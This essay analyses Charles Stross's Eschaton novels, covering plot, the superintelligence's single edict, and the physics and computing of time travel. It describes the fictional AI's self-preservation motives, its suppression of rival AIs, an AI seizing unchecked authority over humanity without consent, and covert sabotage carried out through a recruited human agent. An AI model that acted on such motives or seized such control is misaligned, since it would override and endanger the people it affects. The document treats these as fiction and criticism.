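# The Eschaton in Charles Stross's Singularity Sky and Iron Sunrise: a superintelligence that forbids time travel

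## What is the Eschaton, and what happens in the two novels?

The Eschaton is a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, in two science fiction novels by the British writer Charles Stross, *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004). It removes nine tenths of humanity from Earth in a single day, resettles these people on planets around other stars, and gives everyone one law, which forbids using time travel to interfere with the Eschaton's past. Its name is the theological term for the end of history.

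Stross, born in Leeds in 1964, worked as a pharmacist and then as a programmer and computer journalist before he took up fiction full time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* entry identifies the singularity as the idea that has shaped his career most. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict. Stross took the concept from the American novelist Vernor Vinge. He finished a first draft of *Singularity Sky* by 1998, while working for an internet start-up, but took several more years to sell it. Ace Books published it in the summer of 2003 and the sequel, *Iron Sunrise*, a year later. Both reached the shortlist for the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction, and Stross then gave up the series. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) has no connection with the two Eschaton books, as he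 said in Jon Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), an online discussion with readers. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), on the programmer John Walker's website, mistakenly traces the Eschaton's history to *Accelerando*.

### The day the people vanished

The fictional history begins in the mid to late twenty-first century, on an Earth much like the real one. The population has just passed ten billion. Computer designers have begun to use closed timelike curves, paths through space and time that return to their own past. A computer with access to such a path can send a signal to itself at an earlier time, and so use results it has not yet calculated. This brings superhuman machine intelligence within reach.

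Then, in one day, about nine billion of the world's ten billion people disappear. As the online magazine Strange Horizons points out in its review, everything happens so quickly that nobody knows a superintelligence exists until it does this. The superintelligence leaves a short message, the edict, on the computer networks and on new monuments on Earth and the other inner planets. The characters call the event the Singularity, so in these books the word refers to a particular day as well as a general idea.

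Summaries of the novels disagree about where the Eschaton came from. Monsen's (2005) *Iron Sunrise*, a review for a society of libertarian science fiction readers, describes it as a human creation that became self-aware. Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* describes it as an entity from the distant future that reached back in time to scatter humanity. The edict partly supports both accounts, since in it the Eschaton says it is descended from humans and exists in their future. An intelligence that can send information to its own past need not have a single clear origin date, and the plots work on either reading.

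### Earth afterwards, and the scattered worlds

The loss of so many people wrecks Earth's economy and governments, and the old nation states never return. Some 15,000 small polities replace them, and about 900 of these belong to a new United Nations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which in reality is the volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet, has taken over the old organization's name and charitable work. Fourmilab's review of the first novel attributes the end of government to the cornucopia machine, a molecular assembler that can make or copy almost any object, including itself, because people who can have goods for the asking find that they can do without a state and most of the old economy.

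People on this Earth buy law as a service. Martin Springfield, one of the two main characters, tells a foreign policeman that he gets his legislation and insurance from Pinkertons, a private security firm, and that he remains a citizen of the People's Republic of West Yorkshire only out of nostalgia. Black Gate's reviewer finds this portrayal thin, because no scene in *Singularity Sky* takes place on Earth and readers never see the system at work. The complaint is fair, since readers learn about Earth's anarchism mostly through remarks like Martin's.

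People on Earth don't learn what happened to the missing until a century later. By then starships can jump from place to place faster than light, and one of the first expeditions finds some of the missing people's descendants at Barnard's Star, about six light years from the Sun (a light year is the distance light travels in a year). The Eschaton had sent the nine billion through wormholes, tunnels that join distant regions of space, to habitable planets around other stars. The wormholes also sent them back in time by one year for every light year of distance. People sent to a planet a thousand light years away therefore arrived a thousand years before they left, and their descendants had more than a millennium of separate history by the time the first ship from Earth could reach them.

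Further exploration shows that the colonies span a region some 6,000 light years wide. The publisher Penguin Random House describes them as scattered over three thousand years and a thousand parsecs (roughly 3,300 light years). The figures roughly agree if Earth sits near the middle of the region, with the most distant colonies about 3,000 light years away and 3,000 years back in time.

The Eschaton gave the settlers cornucopia machines, which met their material needs and let them rebuild advanced technology. In Fourmilab's reading of *Iron Sunrise*, colonies that sank into barbarism or constant war did so mostly because of bad ideas rather than their surroundings. Some worlds caught up with Earth or overtook it, while others rejected advanced technology on principle and revived political systems from Earth's past. Each world has a monument in a prominent place with the edict carved into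 it.

Summaries also differ on how long after the Singularity the novels take place, though neither plot depends on the number. Strange Horizons gives three hundred years and Penguin Random House four hundred. A gap of about 150 years, which puts *Singularity Sky* in the early twenty-third century, is long enough for the century of isolation and some decades of trade and diplomacy after it.

### The edict

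The text has three parts. In the first, the Eschaton gives its name and denies that it is humanity's god. In the second, it says it is descended from humans and exists in their future. The third is the only command, which Goodreads' *Singularity Sky Quotes* reproduces from the novel: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

Causality is the principle that causes come before their effects. A causality violation is an effect that comes before its cause, such as a message that arrives before anyone has sent it or a warship that reaches a battle before it has left port. Such violations would be useful in war, because an admiral who hears on Wednesday that the enemy struck on Tuesday could order the fleet to be waiting at the target on Monday. But anyone able to change Monday could, in principle, also change any earlier day, including the days on which the Eschaton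 came into being.

The reach of the rule depends on the phrase "light cone", a term from physics. The light cone of an event is the set of all events that it can influence, or that can influence it, at or below the speed of light. Without faster-than-light travel, for example, a star that explodes a hundred light years away cannot affect Earth for a hundred years. The Eschaton's historic light cone therefore includes everything that could have affected its own history. Taken literally, the edict does not cover a violation too remote ever to affect that history. Strange Horizons paraphrases it as a ban on all travel into the past for any reason, which is broader than the wording, though the characters do treat the rule as binding on every human world.

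The edict doesn't specify what "or else" means, but the characters know from past punishments. The Eschaton has hurled objects into offending planets at close to the speed of light and blown up stars to sterilise whole regions around them.

### *Singularity Sky*

The first novel opens on Rochard's World, a remote colony of the New Republic, an authoritarian interstellar state with an emperor and a hereditary aristocracy. The state restricts most of its subjects to roughly the technology of late nineteenth-century Europe. Mobile phones, which ordinary citizens may not own, begin to fall from the sky. They come from the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, which run as software without bodies of their own. The Festival offers anyone who picks up a phone whatever they ask for if they tell it something it does not know. Burya Rubenstein, a radical journalist exiled to the colony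 for leading an uprising, asks for a cornucopia machine, which can copy itself. He offers in exchange a political tract arguing that a hereditary ruling class cannot survive once the people own such machines. The Festival accepts, and within days the colony's economy and government are collapsing.

Forty light years away, in the capital, New Prague, the government mistakes these events for an invasion and prepares a fleet. Martin Springfield, a freelance engineer, is there to upgrade the navy's starship drives. Rachel Mansour, an agent of the United Nations' disarmament committee, is about 150 years old but looks to be in her twenties. She has come because she suspects that the navy plans to reach Rochard's World by travelling into the past, which would bring the Eschaton's anger down on many inhabited worlds. She recruits Martin to watch for signs of such a plan, not knowing that for ten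 years he has done occasional jobs for the Eschaton, through a contact who uses the name Herman and is the Eschaton itself. Herman has told him to sabotage the plan just enough to make it look unworkable, and he does this by adding a tiny error to the drive software.

Both travel on the flagship, Martin as a contractor and Rachel as a diplomatic observer, and they fall in love on the way. Vassily Muller, a young secret policeman, has Martin arrested and put before a sham court martial, hoping that Rachel will give herself away. She breaks up the trial and escapes with Martin in a lifeboat built by her small cornucopia machine. The Festival's automated defences then destroy the fleet. On the planet, Rubenstein finds that people with unlimited wealth have no more use for his revolutionary committees than they had for the old governor. Rachel was supposed to smuggle him a cornucopia machine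 to undermine the regime, but by the time she hands it over, it no longer matters. The Festival moves on to another star. Some of the colonists return to life under the old order, and others gather in a second city, where Rachel and Martin keep a small shop until they can get passage home.

In a 2003 discussion with readers led by Cory Doctorow, Doctorow asked Stross what *Singularity Sky* was about. Stross called it a critique of conservatism, meaning the kind that denies that people are of equal worth, not the everyday kind that values self-reliance and minding one's own business. The central conflict in the novel is therefore between the New Republic and the Festival. The Eschaton almost never appears directly and, as far as the reader sees, acts through one engineer.

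### *Iron Sunrise*

In the sequel, Iron Sunrise, a prosperous and rather dull trading world called Moscow is destroyed when its star explodes. Stars like the Sun do not explode on their own, so somebody must have caused it, very possibly with technology that the edict forbids. Moscow had kept a hidden fleet of slower-than-light warships as a deterrent, and these now set out to avenge it by attacking New Dresden, a planet of eight hundred million people with which Moscow had a trade dispute. Penguin Random House describes New Dresden as innocent. The ships will arrive in thirty-five years. Two of Moscow's surviving ambassadors, acting together, can send a code that recalls the fleet, while three can send another code that makes the attack irrevocable. Someone is killing the ambassadors one by one, and if fewer than two remain, nobody can recall the fleet. The United Nations sends Rachel, by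 now married to Martin, to protect the remaining ambassadors and find the killer.

The other thread follows Victoria Strowger, a teenager who hates her name and calls herself Wednesday. She grew up on one of Moscow's space stations with an invisible friend, Herman, who advises her through her implants and occasionally asks a favour in return. As the residents evacuate the station ahead of the blast from the star, Wednesday runs one last dangerous errand for him and sees something she doesn't understand. About three years later, professional killers come after her in her family's new home. She escapes, finds her family dead, and with Herman's help boards a passenger liner, the *Romanov*, where she befriends Frank Johnson, a war correspondent. Rachel and Martin join the same ship because its route matches the pattern of the assassinations.

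The ReMastered, a totalitarian movement whose members can control other people like puppets, are responsible for both the destruction of the star and the deaths of the ambassadors. They store their victims' minds for use by a god they expect to bring into existence. In *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, elfs (2007) read this "unborn god" as a future rival to the Eschaton. Monsen's main complaint was that the ending leaves this larger struggle unresolved and seems to require a third book.

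### What the Eschaton leaves alone

Publishers Weekly's review of *Singularity Sky* (2003) describes the Eschaton as a being that "essentially rules the universe". This is accurate if ruling means having final authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an arrangement a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton doesn't have to govern from day to day, and the Eschaton does not. It appoints no officials, collects no taxes, and makes no laws apart from its one prohibition. Nor does it require people to follow a particular way of life.

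The variety of worlds in the two novels supports this. Earth has no state. The New Republic has kept a secret police and a rigid class system for generations without objection from the Eschaton, which takes an interest only when the navy contemplates time travel. When the victors in a civil war there destroyed the last of the cornucopia machines the Eschaton had provided, it did not replace them. The Eschaton also doesn't ask for worship. Its edict borrows the language of the Ten Commandments, but the Eschaton opens it by denying that it is a god, and Herman deals with Martin and Wednesday through pay, advice and favours.

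The Eschaton showed no such restraint at the start, when it moved nine billion people to other planets without asking any of them and brought down every government on Earth. Its hands-off policy began only afterwards. Since then, humans have done much of the routine work of keeping the peace with the Eschaton. In *Iron Sunrise*, Rachel and Martin work as arms inspectors, and their first duty is to see that nobody on Earth, or on the worlds that buy its technology, gives the Eschaton a reason to act.

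## Why does the story need a machine that polices causality?

Stross wanted to write a space opera, science fiction with starships, empires and battles across many worlds, but he took seriously two ideas that make this difficult. The singularity, in its usual form, leaves no human characters to write about. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a ship that can travel faster than light can also reach the past, where its crew could undo the plot. In the 2003 discussion that Lebkowsky introduced, Stross explained that the Eschaton deals with both problems. He described the singularity as a crack across the road ahead of every writer of space opera, and the Eschaton as his tap-dance around it. The machine was also a "mechanism for squaring faster than light travel" with the principle that causes come before effects.

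Stross mentions the Eschaton late in his account, as one of a few "random factors" that went into the book along with the New Republic, its navy and the Festival. Nothing in that account suggests that he first worked out how a superintelligence would behave and then designed the Eschaton accordingly. A novelist needs characters who are free to get into trouble, and a superintelligence that leaves them alone gives them that freedom.

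Stross gave more of the background in a May 2013 blog post, *Crib sheet: Singularity Sky*. In the 1990s he was reading the novelist David Weber, whose space navies fight much as Nelson's did, and he wondered why the two sides in such stories are always evenly matched. In a galaxy full of different societies, a fleet should sometimes meet an opponent centuries more advanced. Such a story needs many human worlds at different levels of technology, and ships fast enough to carry a war between them. The scattering of humanity gave him the worlds, and the edict let him use the ships. Based on the dates in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009), he wrote the first version in 1995 and 1996, a few years after Vinge's essay on the singularity (1993) and the physicist Stephen Hawking's argument that nature does not permit time machines (1992).

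### Human characters after a singularity

In the 1960s Vinge proposed a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can invent a character who is richer or stronger than himself, but a far more intelligent character would think of things the author cannot. Fourmilab's reviewer argues more broadly that a singularity rules out the extrapolation that science fiction depends on.

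A singularity also raises the problem of what would be left to write about. In *Response, Part 2*, a reply to critics on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Stross (2009) quoted Vinge's remark that the singularity "contradicts our most deeply held notions of being". Stross thinks the purpose of fiction is to explore the human condition, and he found it extremely hard to write a story without human beings that anybody would want to read. Even *Accelerando*, which follows a family through a singularity, keeps its human characters as they become obsolete.

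Other novels found ways around this problem. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, which Strange Horizons places first in the line of singularity fiction, the characters are inside fields that stop time when the event happens, and they emerge to an empty Earth. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which Stross credited with making plain the obstacles to space opera, Vinge divides the galaxy into zones with different physical laws. Ships can travel faster than light only in the outer zones, and minds far beyond human ones can exist only in the outermost, so people elsewhere can go on living as people. The SF Encyclopedia finds another method in *Accelerando*, where characters who keep their essential humanity watch from outside as the solar system is remade.

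*Singularity Sky* opens long after the superintelligence has come and withdrawn, leaving behind billions of people with ordinary minds and quarrels and a wide choice of political systems. The edict also helps keep things that way. Computing with time loops led to the Eschaton, so a ban on causality violation closes that route to anyone who wants to build a second one. The ban still allows lesser machines. Martin lists weakly superhuman artificial intelligences among the things the Festival brings to Rochard's World.

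Stross acknowledged that removing the superintelligence solved only part of the problem. When another participant in the 2003 discussion asked him how anyone could write a believable near future, he answered that prediction would be hard even for a writer who thought artificial intelligence impossible. He argued that a computer scientist from 1960 could understand the design of a mobile phone but would struggle to foresee its effects on social life. He also cited Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, which he considered one of the best novels of the 1980s, and which never uses the word "nanotechnology" because Eric Drexler's book on the subject had not yet appeared. Stross expected his own work to have similar gaps.

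When asked how plausible *Singularity Sky* was, Stross replied "not very", because the book relies on a powerful force, the Eschaton, to hold the universe together in a form convenient for people, and because it includes faster-than-light travel. He thought *Accelerando* was more rigorous because it starts much closer to the present.

His later remarks are consistent with this. In 2009 Stross called himself a "wildly vacillating agnostic" about the singularity, though he found it a good idea to experiment with. A year earlier he had told Locus, the trade magazine of science fiction, that writers take faster-than-light travel, artificial intelligence and the singularity too much for granted, when all three are still speculative. Even the first novel's title is a misleading guide to his views. In an interview for Nekoplz's *From Dungeons to Singularity*, he explained that he had called the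 book *Festival of Fools*, but the publisher's marketing staff wanted a change because another book on the list had a similar name. He said the new title indicates nothing about the contents.

### How a faster-than-light signal reaches the past

Einstein based special relativity, which he published in 1905, on two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed in a straight line, and everyone measures the same speed for light in a vacuum. These assumptions imply that people moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

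Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a long spaceship. The crew find that the light reaches the bow and the stern at the same time. People on a space station watching the ship fly past also find that the light travels at the same speed in both directions. But they see the stern moving towards the light and the bow moving away from it, so by the station's clocks the light reaches the stern first. Both descriptions are correct. The disagreement causes no trouble as long as nothing travels faster than light, because it affects only the order of events too far apart for either to influence the other. If one event can cause another, everyone agrees which came first.

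A faster-than-light signal removes that protection, as an example with two ships and some arithmetic can show. Einstein noticed the problem in 1907, and in 1910 he and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld described such a signal as a means "to telegraph into the past".

Two ships, the *Heron* and the *Swift*, part at 0.8 times the speed of light, and both crews set their clocks to zero at that moment. Each ship has a transmitter whose signals cross any distance instantly, as measured by the crew that sends them. Relativity makes moving clocks run slow. At this speed the factor is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so each crew finds that the other ship's clock advances 0.6 years for every year on its own.

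When the *Heron*'s clock reads year 10, its crew send a question. By their reckoning, the *Swift* is now 8 light years away and its clock reads 10 × 0.6, or year 6. The question arrives then, and the *Swift*'s crew answer at once. They can equally regard themselves as standing still and the *Heron* as moving, so by their reckoning the *Heron*'s clock reads 6 × 0.6, or year 3.6, when they reply. The answer reaches the *Heron* at year 3.6, which is 6.4 years before its crew sent the question. If the answer is a warning not to ask, and the crew obey it, they never send the question that prompted it.

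The signals do not have to be instant. The table shows the result for the same two ships when the *Heron* sends a question at year 10. Each signal's speed is measured by the ship that sends it.

| Speed of signals | *Swift*'s clock when the question arrives | *Heron*'s clock when the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light (radio) | Year 30 | Year 90 |
| Twice the speed of light | Year 10 | Year 10 |
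| Ten times the speed of light | Year 6.5 | Year 4.3 |
| Instant | Year 6 | Year 3.6 |

With radio, the crew wait eighty years for their answer. At twice the speed of light, the answer arrives at the moment they ask, and at any higher speed it arrives before they ask.

The ships also don't have to move at close to 0.8 of light speed. For instant signals, the gain in years equals the distance in light years multiplied by the relative speed as a fraction of the speed of light. In the example, that is 8 × 0.8, or 6.4 years. A long distance can therefore make up for a low speed. If a relay station a thousand light years from Earth were receding at 30 kilometres a second, its answer would reach Earth about five weeks before the question left. That speed is one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and roughly how fast the Earth moves round the Sun. The colonies in the novels span some 6,000 light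 years, so with instant signals the ordinary drift of stars and planets would be enough to give an admiral weeks of warning.

### How to keep causes before effects

Stross returned to the subject in a 2010 blog post, which a critic quoted and partly disputed on the blog Triplanetary (2010). Stross wrote that faster-than-light travel appears to be a precondition for space opera on a grand scale, and that anyone who permits violations of special relativity also implicitly permits time travel. The critic recognised this as a rule familiar to science fiction readers, that an author may pick any two of relativity, faster-than-light travel and causality.

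The rule is sound, but Stross's wording is slightly too strong, because one way of violating special relativity avoids time travel. Suppose every faster-than-light signal is instant by the *Heron*'s clocks, whoever sends it. The question still leaves at year 10 and reaches the *Swift* at year 6 on that ship's clock, but the answer now returns to the *Heron* at year 10, the moment the question was asked. The *Swift*'s crew would calculate that the question had reached them more than ten years before it was sent, but they could not exploit this, because no message could get back to its sender before it was sent.

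Physicists call a privileged standard of time like this a preferred frame. A natural candidate is the frame of an observer who sees the microwave radiation left over from the early universe as equally warm in all directions. But if starship travel depended on a preferred frame, it would violate Einstein's first assumption, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone. Experiments have found no sign that those laws favor any frame.

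An author can also do without faster-than-light travel. Stross did so in *Saturn's Children* (2008), which also rules out a singularity and has robots with minds modelled on human ones as its characters. The plot of *Singularity Sky* would not work that way. Rochard's World is forty light years from the capital, so a fleet limited to the speed of light would arrive more than forty years after the phones fell, long after the visitor it was sent to fight had left.

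The Eschaton lets Stross keep both relativity and the starships. The loop between the *Heron* and the *Swift* depends on two signals, one out and one back, from senders in different states of motion. Either signal alone would upset people's ideas about the order of distant events but do no harm. Speculative physics has a parallel in the tube of distorted space that the Russian physicist Sergey Krasnikov described in 1995, through which a traveller could return from a distant star almost at once. One tube preserves causality, but in 1997 Allen Everett and Thomas Roman showed that two tubes, laid side by side in opposite directions, would make a time machine. A guardian of causality can therefore allow starships, trade and even war, and step in only when somebody combines journeys into a loop.

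In the novels, merchants and diplomats travel between the stars without breaking the edict, and the danger comes from the route a ship takes. As Black Gate's reviewer observes, *Singularity Sky* treats faster-than-light travel as potentially equivalent to time travel, and the New Republic's fleet sets out to exploit this. The fleet can do so with its ordinary warships, so Rachel has to worry about navigation plans as well as weapons.

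With this solution, causality depends on obedience rather than on the nature of the universe. Broderick (2002), in *Stross's post-Singularity novels*, shared a blurb for the novel with an online mailing list. It came from Big Engine, a small British press that planned to publish the book before going out of business, and it advertised the Eschaton as a force that maintains relativity and cause and effect "with an iron fist". The blurb is right about cause and effect, but relativity in these books needs no enforcement, just as in reality.

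### Why one year per light year

When the Eschaton scattered humanity, it also sent people into the past, and it seems to have chosen the rate carefully: one year back per light year of distance. The figures that follow are calculated from that rate, not taken from the novels. The calculation assumes that the colonies are roughly at rest relative to Earth and measures all times and speeds by Earth's clocks.

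Settlers bound for a colony 100 light years away, for example, leave Earth on the day of the Singularity and arrive 100 years earlier. Light from their first campfire takes 100 years to reach Earth, so it arrives just as they leave. In physics terms, their arrival lies exactly on the past light cone of their departure, the set of events whose light reaches Earth at that moment. Nobody on Earth could have seen the colony or received a radio warning from it any sooner. If the wormhole had sent the settlers back 101 years, astronomers with a good enough telescope could have watched them make camp a year before they left. One year per light year is therefore the longest head start the Eschaton could give the colonies without letting news of them reach Earth too soon.

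The same ratio also prevents any colony from interfering with the founding of another, even though some began thousands of years before others. Every group of settlers arrives at a point on a single light cone, and nothing slower than light can travel between two points on such a cone. At best, light from the founding of a distant colony can reach a nearer one in the same direction just as the nearer colony's settlers step out of the wormhole.

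The first light from every colony, near or far, therefore reaches Earth on the day of the Singularity. A settler at Barnard's Star who built a strong enough radio transmitter in the first week could have told the people left behind where everyone had gone, and the message would have arrived within a week of the disappearance. This is hard to reconcile with the plot, in which Earth learns nothing for a century. Nobody may have been listening because Earth's economy was wrecked, or the signals may have been too faint to notice.

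The protection fails as soon as a colony builds a faster-than-light ship. Suppose a ship travelling at ten times the speed of light leaves the colony 100 light years away on the day the settlers arrive, which is 100 years before they set out from Earth. The voyage takes 10 years, so the ship reaches Earth 90 years before they set out. From a colony 3,000 light years away, the same kind of ship would arrive 2,700 years early, in about the seventh century BC. Its crew could change the history that produced computers, the nine billion settlers and the Eschaton.

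The colonists also had cornucopia machines and plenty of time to try. On the more distant world, a ship of that speed would have been a danger for 2,700 years, until a direct flight to Earth could no longer arrive before the Singularity. The monuments had to display the edict in every colony from the beginning, long before anyone on Earth could read it, because the settlers were the people best placed to break it. By the time of the novels, a ship that flies straight to Earth arrives after the Singularity, so anyone who wants to reach an earlier date has to construct a loop.

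### Hawking's conjecture and the Eschaton's rule

In *Chronology Protection Conjecture* (1992), Hawking proposed that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from forming. He joked that there seemed to be a Chronology Protection Agency, which "makes the universe safe for historians". In Stross's novels, the Eschaton is in effect that agency.

Hawking considered what happens just before a time machine starts to work. According to quantum theory, small fluctuations of energy run through even empty space all the time. Suppose someone adjusts a wormhole until light can pass through it, cross the ordinary space outside, and return to its starting point at the moment it left. A fluctuation that follows this path meets and reinforces itself, then goes round again. By Hawking's calculation, the energy grows without limit, and its gravity would warp or destroy the wormhole before anybody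 could use it to visit the past.

The Eschaton's wormholes have exactly this setting. Light from a new colony reaches Earth at the instant the settlers leave, so it could enter the wormhole with them and repeat the circuit. If Hawking was right, one year back in time per light year is the point at which the laws of physics would prevent time travel, and the settlers' wormholes should have collapsed, so the novels' premise works only if his conjecture is false.

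Physicists have not ruled out such a universe. Sung-Won Kim and Kip Thorne argued in 1991 that the build-up of energy might stop before it did any damage, because the known laws of physics cease to apply at extremely small scales. In 1997 Bernard Kay, Marek Radzikowski and Robert Wald proved that the approximate theory used in such calculations breaks down at the boundary where time loops begin, so settling the question requires a full quantum theory of gravity. Hawking also offered, more lightly, the evidence that no "hordes of tourists from the future" have turned up. In the novels, the Eschaton's vigilance would equally explain their absence.

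More recent work raises the possibility of harmless time loops. In *Life on a Closed Timelike Curve* (2025), the physicist Lorenzo Gavassino analysed a spaceship travelling round such a loop in an idealised, symmetrical universe. He found that quantum mechanics forces everything aboard back to its original state by the end of the trip. Broken things mend, and the travellers lose their memories of it. Under those conditions, nobody could carry a warning into the past and no paradox could arise. The result applies to one simple model, not to fleets of faster-than-light warships. But if something like it held everywhere, the Eschaton would have nothing to fear from the New Republic's navy, so the edict makes sense only in a universe where people can change the past.

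The story needs a ban on time travel that people are able to break. The New Republic secretly plans to break it, Rachel tries to stop them, and Martin works for the Eschaton, which enforces it. Stross could have made time travel physically impossible, much as Vinge built limits on intelligence into the geography of his universe, and the starships would still have worked. But then there would be no conspiracy to break the ban, and no government would have a reason to send a spy to prevent it.

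Within the story, an enforcer also differs from a law of nature. Hawking's conjecture, if true, applies everywhere and at all times without anyone enforcing it, but the Eschaton has to find out about a violation before it can respond. Herman's need for human agents suggests that it cannot or will not do everything itself. Its ban covers only its own historic light cone, while a law of physics would protect everybody's history. The Eschaton also used time travel itself to settle the colonies, but forbids others to use it against its past.

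## Why would a superintelligence forbid time travel?

The edict gives no reason for its one command, but the history in the novels suggests two motives. The Eschaton may be protecting its own existence, since anyone who can change events before its creation might prevent it from being created. It may also want to prevent rivals. A computer that receives results from its own future is enormously powerful. Machines in the novels first surpassed humans this way, and another such computer might grow into a second Eschaton.

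Reviewers usually explain the ban as self-preservation. Fourmilab gives the example of someone travelling back to before the Eschaton emerged on Earth to prevent the singularity, and Strange Horizons says the Eschaton punishes violators to protect its own timeline. The edict's wording supports this explanation, because it forbids causality violation within the Eschaton's historic light cone, where anyone trying to interfere with its origin would have to act.

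Yet some time machines pose no such danger. In 1988 the physicist Kip Thorne and his colleagues described one made from a wormhole with two mouths. Its builders take one mouth on a round trip at nearly the speed of light, so that it ages less than the other. A message sent into the travelled mouth then comes out of the stationary one before it was sent. Such a machine can't send anything back to a date before it was finished. A wormhole completed in the twenty-third century therefore could not threaten an Eschaton that arose in the twenty-first, and neither could a computer that receives its own results only a second early. The edict makes no exception for either. Self-preservation explains a ban on flying faster-than-light ships in loops, which could take them to dates before they were built, but banning these more limited machines makes more sense if the Eschaton also fears competitors.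 It has some reason to in *Iron Sunrise*, where the ReMastered hope to create a god of their own.

### Moravec's circuits

The strength of the rivalry motive depends on how much a computer would gain from a time loop. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early answer in *Time Travel and Computing* (1991). He left the physics of time machines to others and supposed that somebody could package one as a cheap electronic part, which he called a negative delay element. It outputs the signal that its input will receive a fixed time later.

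An ordinary logic gate takes a few billionths of a second to respond to a change in its input. Moravec imagined connecting a gate's output back to its input through a negative delay of the same length. The two delays cancel, so the gate's input has to match its output.

His first circuit uses an amplifier, a gate whose output equals its input. The output travels back in time and becomes the input. Both 1 and 0 are consistent, so the loop can take either value when someone switches it on, and it then keeps that value.

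The second circuit uses an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. If a 1 goes in, a 0 comes out and travels back in time, contradicting the 1. This is an electronic version of the grandfather paradox, in which a traveller kills his own grandfather and so is never born to make the trip. Moravec thought the outcome would depend on how the circuit represents the two values. If they are light beams exactly out of step, they cancel and the circuit fails to turn on. If they are voltages, the circuit settles about halfway between 0 and 1, because an inverter leaves that value unchanged. In a normal circuit the slightest disturbance would tip the voltage towards 0 or 1, but the loop keeps it balanced.

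The programmer Hal Finney (2001) applied this to a human case in an online discussion. Another participant had imagined a contrarian who learns from the future what he is about to say and always says the opposite. Finney suggested that the contrarian would receive a garbled or ambiguous message, because nothing else would be stable.

In the third circuit, Moravec replaced the gate with a small computer that takes an approximate solution to a problem and improves it. For example, an old method for finding the square root of 2 takes a guess, divides 2 by it, and averages the result with the guess. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. An ordinary computer repeats the step until the answer is good enough. In the loop, the number that goes in must equal the number that comes out, and the only positive number that the step leaves unchanged (its fixed point) is the square root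 of 2. The circuit shows this number as soon as it is switched on, to as many digits as its wires can carry, without going through the series of improvements.

The same trick works on problems where no steady improvement is possible. Suppose a travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities, out of about 60 quadrillion possible trips. Moravec's machine takes in one trip and measures it. If the trip is no longer than a chosen limit, the machine sends it back unchanged. Otherwise it sends back the next trip on the list. Only a trip within the limit is a fixed point, so the machine settles on one at once. If no such trip exists, the machine gets stuck in an undecided state. Lowering the limit until the machine gets stuck reveals the shortest trip.

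This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No known method finds solutions to all NP problems in polynomial time, and whether one exists is an open question called P versus NP. Moravec noticed that NP includes problems such as finding the best arrangement of logic gates for a task or the fastest program for a calculation. A machine that could solve these could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same, and in this way a fast calculator could become something like the Eschaton.

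He also asked what a person inside the machine would experience if they measured the trips by hand. He thought the person would receive a single trip, find it short enough, copy it out and send it back, and that nobody would ever see a trip that was too long.

Moravec found chess a harder problem. The length of a round trip is easy to check, but the only general way to check that a chess move is the best one is to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game. He designed a chain of circuits, one for each move, each with its own negative delay. The circuits deep in the chain would have to examine many positions at once in an unobserved quantum superposition, and he did not know whether that was physically possible.

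### What Stross knew of the argument

*Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technological progress, printed Moravec's essay in July 1992. Its readers and contributors, who called themselves Extropians, also ran a mailing list, and Stross took part in it. In October 1998 he posted a joke there, *Bill Gates v.s. the Singularity* (Stross, 1998). It referred to Moravec's arguments about computation and said that if causality violation is possible, a strongly superhuman artificial intelligence would probably use it. It then proposed that Bill Gates was a time traveller who had come to delay the singularity by holding back the development of computers, and that the machines of the future had sent Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, to stop him.

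The joke includes both motives, since its superintelligence computes with time loops and sends an agent into the past to protect its own origin. It was posted in 1998. In the 2003 discussion that Lebkowsky introduced, Stross said he completed *Singularity Sky* in 1998 and early 1999, and R. U. Sirius said he had particularly enjoyed the novel's parody of the Extropians. Stross therefore certainly knew Moravec's argument while he was working on the book. But he had written the first version by 1996, two years before the post, and he has not named Moravec as the source of the Eschaton. Moravec's argument probably influenced the book directly, but this has not been proven.

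In the same months Stross finished *Antibodies*, a short story in which the rivalry is explicit. Secret agents from another timeline try to keep civilisations from developing strong artificial intelligence. They fail when a mathematician proves that NP problems have fast solutions, and new machine intelligences use the discovery to improve themselves. One of the agents tells such a machine that young gods always go after the hardest class of problems they can reach, but "First you kill off any other A.I.s." Another agent wonders whether an American laboratory already keeps a "timelike oracle" in its basement, presumably a computer of Moravec's kind.

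*Antibodies* shows that Stross was thinking about superintelligences that eliminate competitors early, and the story's agents turn out to serve a god. It is set in a different universe from the novels, so it doesn't prove what the Eschaton wants. The story also suggests a gap in the edict. If P equaled NP, as it does in the story, a rival could get much of a time loop's computing power from ordinary hardware without breaking any rule.

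### Deutsch's condition

Moravec's essay relied on informal ideas about how nature might avoid a contradiction. In the same year, 1991, the British physicist David Deutsch turned the idea into a precise rule. He required the state at the end of a closed timelike curve to match the state at the beginning of the loop, and he allowed that state to be probabilistic.

The inverter then has one consistent solution. Let *p* be the probability that a 1 comes out of the loop. The inverter swaps 1s and 0s, so it sends back a 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The two probabilities must be equal, so *p* is one half. For the amplifier, the equation is *p* = *p*, which any probability satisfies. Deutsch resolved the grandfather paradox in the same way. The traveller exists with probability one half and, if he exists, goes back and kills his grandfather, which is why he exists with probability one half. Deutsch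 proved that any system of limited size has a consistent state, so no arrangement of this kind can produce a contradiction.

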